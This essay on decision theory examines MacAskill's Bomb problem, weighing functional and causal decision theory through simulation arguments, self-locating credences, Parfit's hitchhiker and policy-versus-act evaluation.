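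This defence assumes that the simulation sees the same bomb and the same note. MacAskill doesn't specify what it sees, and Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that this detail changes the problem. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. A Maria who sees a bomb then knows that she is real and that the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion. She can safely take Right, because the forecast didn't depend on how she responds to a bomb. Dai thinks his updateless theory also favours Right in that version.

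If the simulation does see the bomb, the predictor must show it the note before she has a forecast to report. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the July 2026 post that proposed pragmatic FDT, points out that if she then leaves the same note in the real room whatever happens, the note carries no information about the bomb. The real Maria can learn something from the note only if the predictor shows the simulation a bomb and a note, then leaves both in the real room if the simulation takes Right and neither if it takes Left.

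The August 2025 post compares Maria's position to waking up in one of two identical white rooms, depending on a coin toss. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take it, since its expected value is $4,950. It would be useless to ask whether you should take it if the coin landed tails, because you can't tell how it landed.

The comparison omits an important difference. The chance of being in each white room is one half whatever you do, but in Bomb, the chance that Maria is the simulation depends on what she and her copy tend to do, because the real Maria sees a bomb only if the copy takes Right.

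### Two choices that support themselves

We can work out what CDT recommends using the self-locating credences from Neal's thirding. We assume that the copy sees the bomb and the note, that she cares about the real Maria as much as about herself, and that a life is worth $10 million.

Suppose first that Maria expects to take Right, and so expects her copy to do the same.

1. The real Maria almost certainly sees the bomb too. Two Marias see it, so her credence in being the copy is about 1/2.
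2. If she is the copy, taking Left would save the real Maria $100.
3. If she is the real Maria, taking Left would cost her $10,000,000 instead of $100.
4. Right is therefore better by about $5 million.

Now suppose that she expects to take Left.

1. The copy takes Left, so the real Maria almost certainly finds an empty box. A Maria who sees a bomb is therefore almost certainly the copy.
2. If she is the copy and takes Right, the predictor will put a bomb in the real Left box. The real Maria, who is expected to take Left even when she sees a bomb, will burn.
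3. If she is the real Maria, taking Left will kill her, but the chance of this is only about 1 in 10²⁴.
4. Left is therefore better by almost $10 million.

Under CDT, each choice is best for Maria if she expects to make it. So if she has always expected to take Right, CDT gives her no reason to take Left, even if she accepts that she may be the simulation. A reader of MacAskill's essay argued that Maria should take Left because she is almost certainly a simulation. But that is true only if she would take Left, so the argument assumes its conclusion. If she would take Right, she has only an even chance of being a simulation.

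Left would support itself in this way even if Maria valued her life at 10³⁰ dollars, even though Right would then be the better policy. As in Dorothea's dilemma, CDT also permits the worst policy, which here is to take Left slightly less than half the time, at an expected cost of about $2.5 million.

The simulation defence works much better for Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the driver simulates Maria at the cash machine. If she expects not to pay, the real Maria is almost certainly still in the desert, so the Maria at the cash machine is almost certainly the copy and can save a life by paying. If she expects to pay, she has an even chance of being the copy, and paying is still better as long as her life is worth more than $2,000. Paying is therefore the only choice that is still best when she expects to make it. The same is true of taking one box when both boxes are transparent. In both cases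 Maria sees the good result of being someone who cooperates, unlike in Bomb, where she sees the bad result of being someone who pays.

The August 2025 post also suggests that Maria is both the simulation and the real person, at different times. This resembles Soares's view that exact duplicates are one person. If he is right, a single decision takes effect in both places, so Maria has to compare taking Left everywhere with taking Right everywhere, and Left is better unless V is above 10²⁶. Whether Maria and her copy are one person or two made no difference to the choice in Newcomb's problem, but it can in Bomb, so the defence there depends on a view about personal identity as well as the claim that Maria may be in the predictor.

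### Changing the simulation

A commenter on the same post proposed that the predictor deduce what Maria would do from a careful analysis of her brain, instead of simulating her. FDT should still favour Left, since the prediction still depends on her decision procedure. But if Maria knows that nobody simulated her, she knows that she and the bomb are real and that taking Left will kill her. CDT then favours Right, whatever she expected to do.

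*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reaches a similar result by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious. Maria is conscious, so she isn't the simulation. A defender who accepts computational sufficiency can reply that a full simulation of her would have to be conscious. This reply doesn't help if the predictor proved what she would choose without simulating her.

Suppose instead that the simulation is conscious but can tell that it is a simulation, perhaps because the walls flicker. Maria's best policy is to take Left in the simulation and Right if she sees a bomb in reality. The predictor sees the simulation take Left, so the real Maria almost always finds an empty box. In the rare case that the predictor makes a mistake, she pays $100 and survives. FDT can favour this policy because the simulation and the real Maria receive different inputs, so nobody has to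 burn. The conflict between FDT and Guaranteed Payoffs therefore returns only if Maria's procedure can't tell the two situations apart.

The right choice also depends on Maria's values. As in Newcomb's problem, a copy who cares only about herself gains nothing by helping the original, and if Maria is real, taking Left burns her. Dai concludes that a selfish Maria should take Right. Another commenter replied that before opening her eyes, even a selfish Maria would want to bind herself to take Left, but agreed that Right would be rational once she had opened them without doing so. Dai thinks people plausibly have some selfish values, but sees no reason to give them to an AI.

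How much the copy must care about the original for Left to be the better choice depends on what she expects to do. Let s again be the value the copy puts on a dollar for the original, relative to a dollar of her own. If she expects to take Left, then Left is better as long as s is above about 10⁻²⁴, so she needs almost no sympathy for the original. If she expects to take Right, even s = 1 doesn't make Left better, because she would be weighing $100 for the original against an even chance of burning to death.

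### Judging the policy or the act

Some defenders of taking Left abandon that choice if the predictor didn't simulate the agent. The reader who said that Maria was almost certainly a simulation also said that she should take Right if the predictor hadn't simulated her and she knew the prediction. Most other defenders instead argue for Left by comparing policies. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argues that people who would take Left virtually never find a bomb there, and quotes Vaniver's remark that blaming them is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

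The analogy is imperfect because the passengers didn't know when they boarded that the plane would crash, whereas Maria can see the bomb. Demski defends the choice more carefully. He thinks nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a choice by how well it does across that whole process. By this standard, a Maria who regrets taking Left is like a gambler who lost a bet at excellent odds. But Maria can still decide against Left after she sees the bomb, while a gambler can't withdraw his stake after the dice have landed. Demski's standard assumes there is a reason she shouldn't change her mind, but doesn't provide one.

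Soares denies that people who follow theories like FDT give up guaranteed payoffs, and says that their critics imagine outcomes that can't happen. Suppose someone tells you that you may have a cookie or a bump on the head, and that you are going to choose the bump. If you choose the cookie, you make that description false, so you can't know what you will get until someone explains what happens in that case. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you die in the desert. Soares therefore divides each problem into the case where the predictor reasoned correctly and the case where it didn't. Everyone agrees that Maria should keep the money if the driver was wrong. If he was right, she can't be in town and not pay.

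Carlsmith asked why someone already in town couldn't make the driver wrong by refusing to pay. Soares replied that that person has no control over whether the driver reasoned correctly. But he granted that a critic could reasonably call his account of what would happen metaphysically wrong.

In Bomb, his method gives almost all the weight to the case in which the predictor was right, and in that case there was never a bomb if Maria takes Left. This works if she uses the error rate from before she looked. But if she sees the bomb and still takes Left, the predictor has certainly made a mistake. MacAskill's problem is well defined, because the predictor is fallible and a real Maria could face this choice, however rarely. Soares would answer that making the predictor nearly perfect instead of perfect shouldn't reverse her choice. That is a fair point about continuity, but it doesn't explain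 why she should ignore what she has seen.

The 2026 critique also describes a case where FDT can't be defended by saying "you would almost never be there". A predictor puts everyone to sleep and simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. It wakes you only if it predicts that you would, and it is right 99.9% of the time. FDT favours cutting off the leg if waking up is worth more to you than the leg. People who follow FDT almost never burn in Bomb, but in this case nearly all of them wake up and later lose a leg. However, the case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of $1,000, so someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay would have to explain why a greater loss makes a difference in principle. The critique avoids this difficulty by separating useful dispositions from rational acts,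 as MacAskill does.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist locks a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay $100 to get the data back. He almost never attacks companies that always refuse, but one that he attacks by mistake suffers a large loss. The post concludes that critics judge the single branch and defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct. It also objects that setting an agonising death against $100 tempts readers to choose the safe option out of fear.

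A reader of MacAskill's essay suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps raising the error rate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and the policy of taking Right costs about $100. FDT's advice to take Left even when you can see the fine no longer seems mad, but following it still costs you $900 more than taking Right, so the disagreement remains.

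### A response that nobody may ever give

In all these cases, the forecast depends on what Maria would do if she saw something she may never see. A decision function has an output for every input, including inputs that never occur. A reader of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this by asking how you would react if the sky turned green. The person imagined in the question sees a green sky, but it doesn't follow that anyone actually sees one.

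To predict Maria in Bomb, the predictor has to find the output of her function for the input "bomb in Left". If it runs a full simulation, and computational sufficiency is true, someone actually sees a bomb and feels afraid. A proof would give the same answer without anyone needing to see anything. The policy comparison is the same in both cases, but only the simulation gives Maria a reason to think she might be inside the predictor.

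The original paper on FDT doesn't distinguish between a predictor that simulates the agent in full and one that only proves something about her. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a post from 2026, quotes the reasoning of the paper's imaginary agent, Fiona, when she sees that the second transparent box is full. She thinks of her present thoughts as the procedure she runs on seeing a full box, which the predictor is predicting and which is "(maybe) implemented by my body". The "maybe" is reasonable if the predictor is simulating her, since her thoughts could be occurring in the simulation. But if the predictor has only proved something about her, the "maybe" isn't reasonable, because only her body could be running these thoughts.

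The 2026 post argues that, without a faithful simulation, FDT's advice makes sense only if one accepts unusual metaphysical claims, such as that Maria might be inside an abstract computation or that unrealised alternatives exist in some way. Its author is sympathetic to such claims but wants FDT's defenders to state them openly. Without them, Maria would have to doubt that her experience was happening, which, the post notes, even Descartes thought impossible. Some readers replied that FDT needs no such claims, because a model used for making decisions doesn't have to describe what exists. That is a good defence of the calculation, but it gives Maria no reason to believe that the bomb she sees might not be there.

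The reader who imagined the green sky takes the opposite view, that seeing something happen isn't enough to know that it is happening. This is true of a procedure, since a proof about Maria's procedure could include the step "I see a bomb, so I am real" without anyone seeing a bomb. But if Maria herself is conscious and knows that the predictor used only a proof, she can correctly conclude from seeing the bomb that she is real and that she should pay $100 to stay alive. If the predictor foresaw this reasoning, though, the bomb is in the box because of it.
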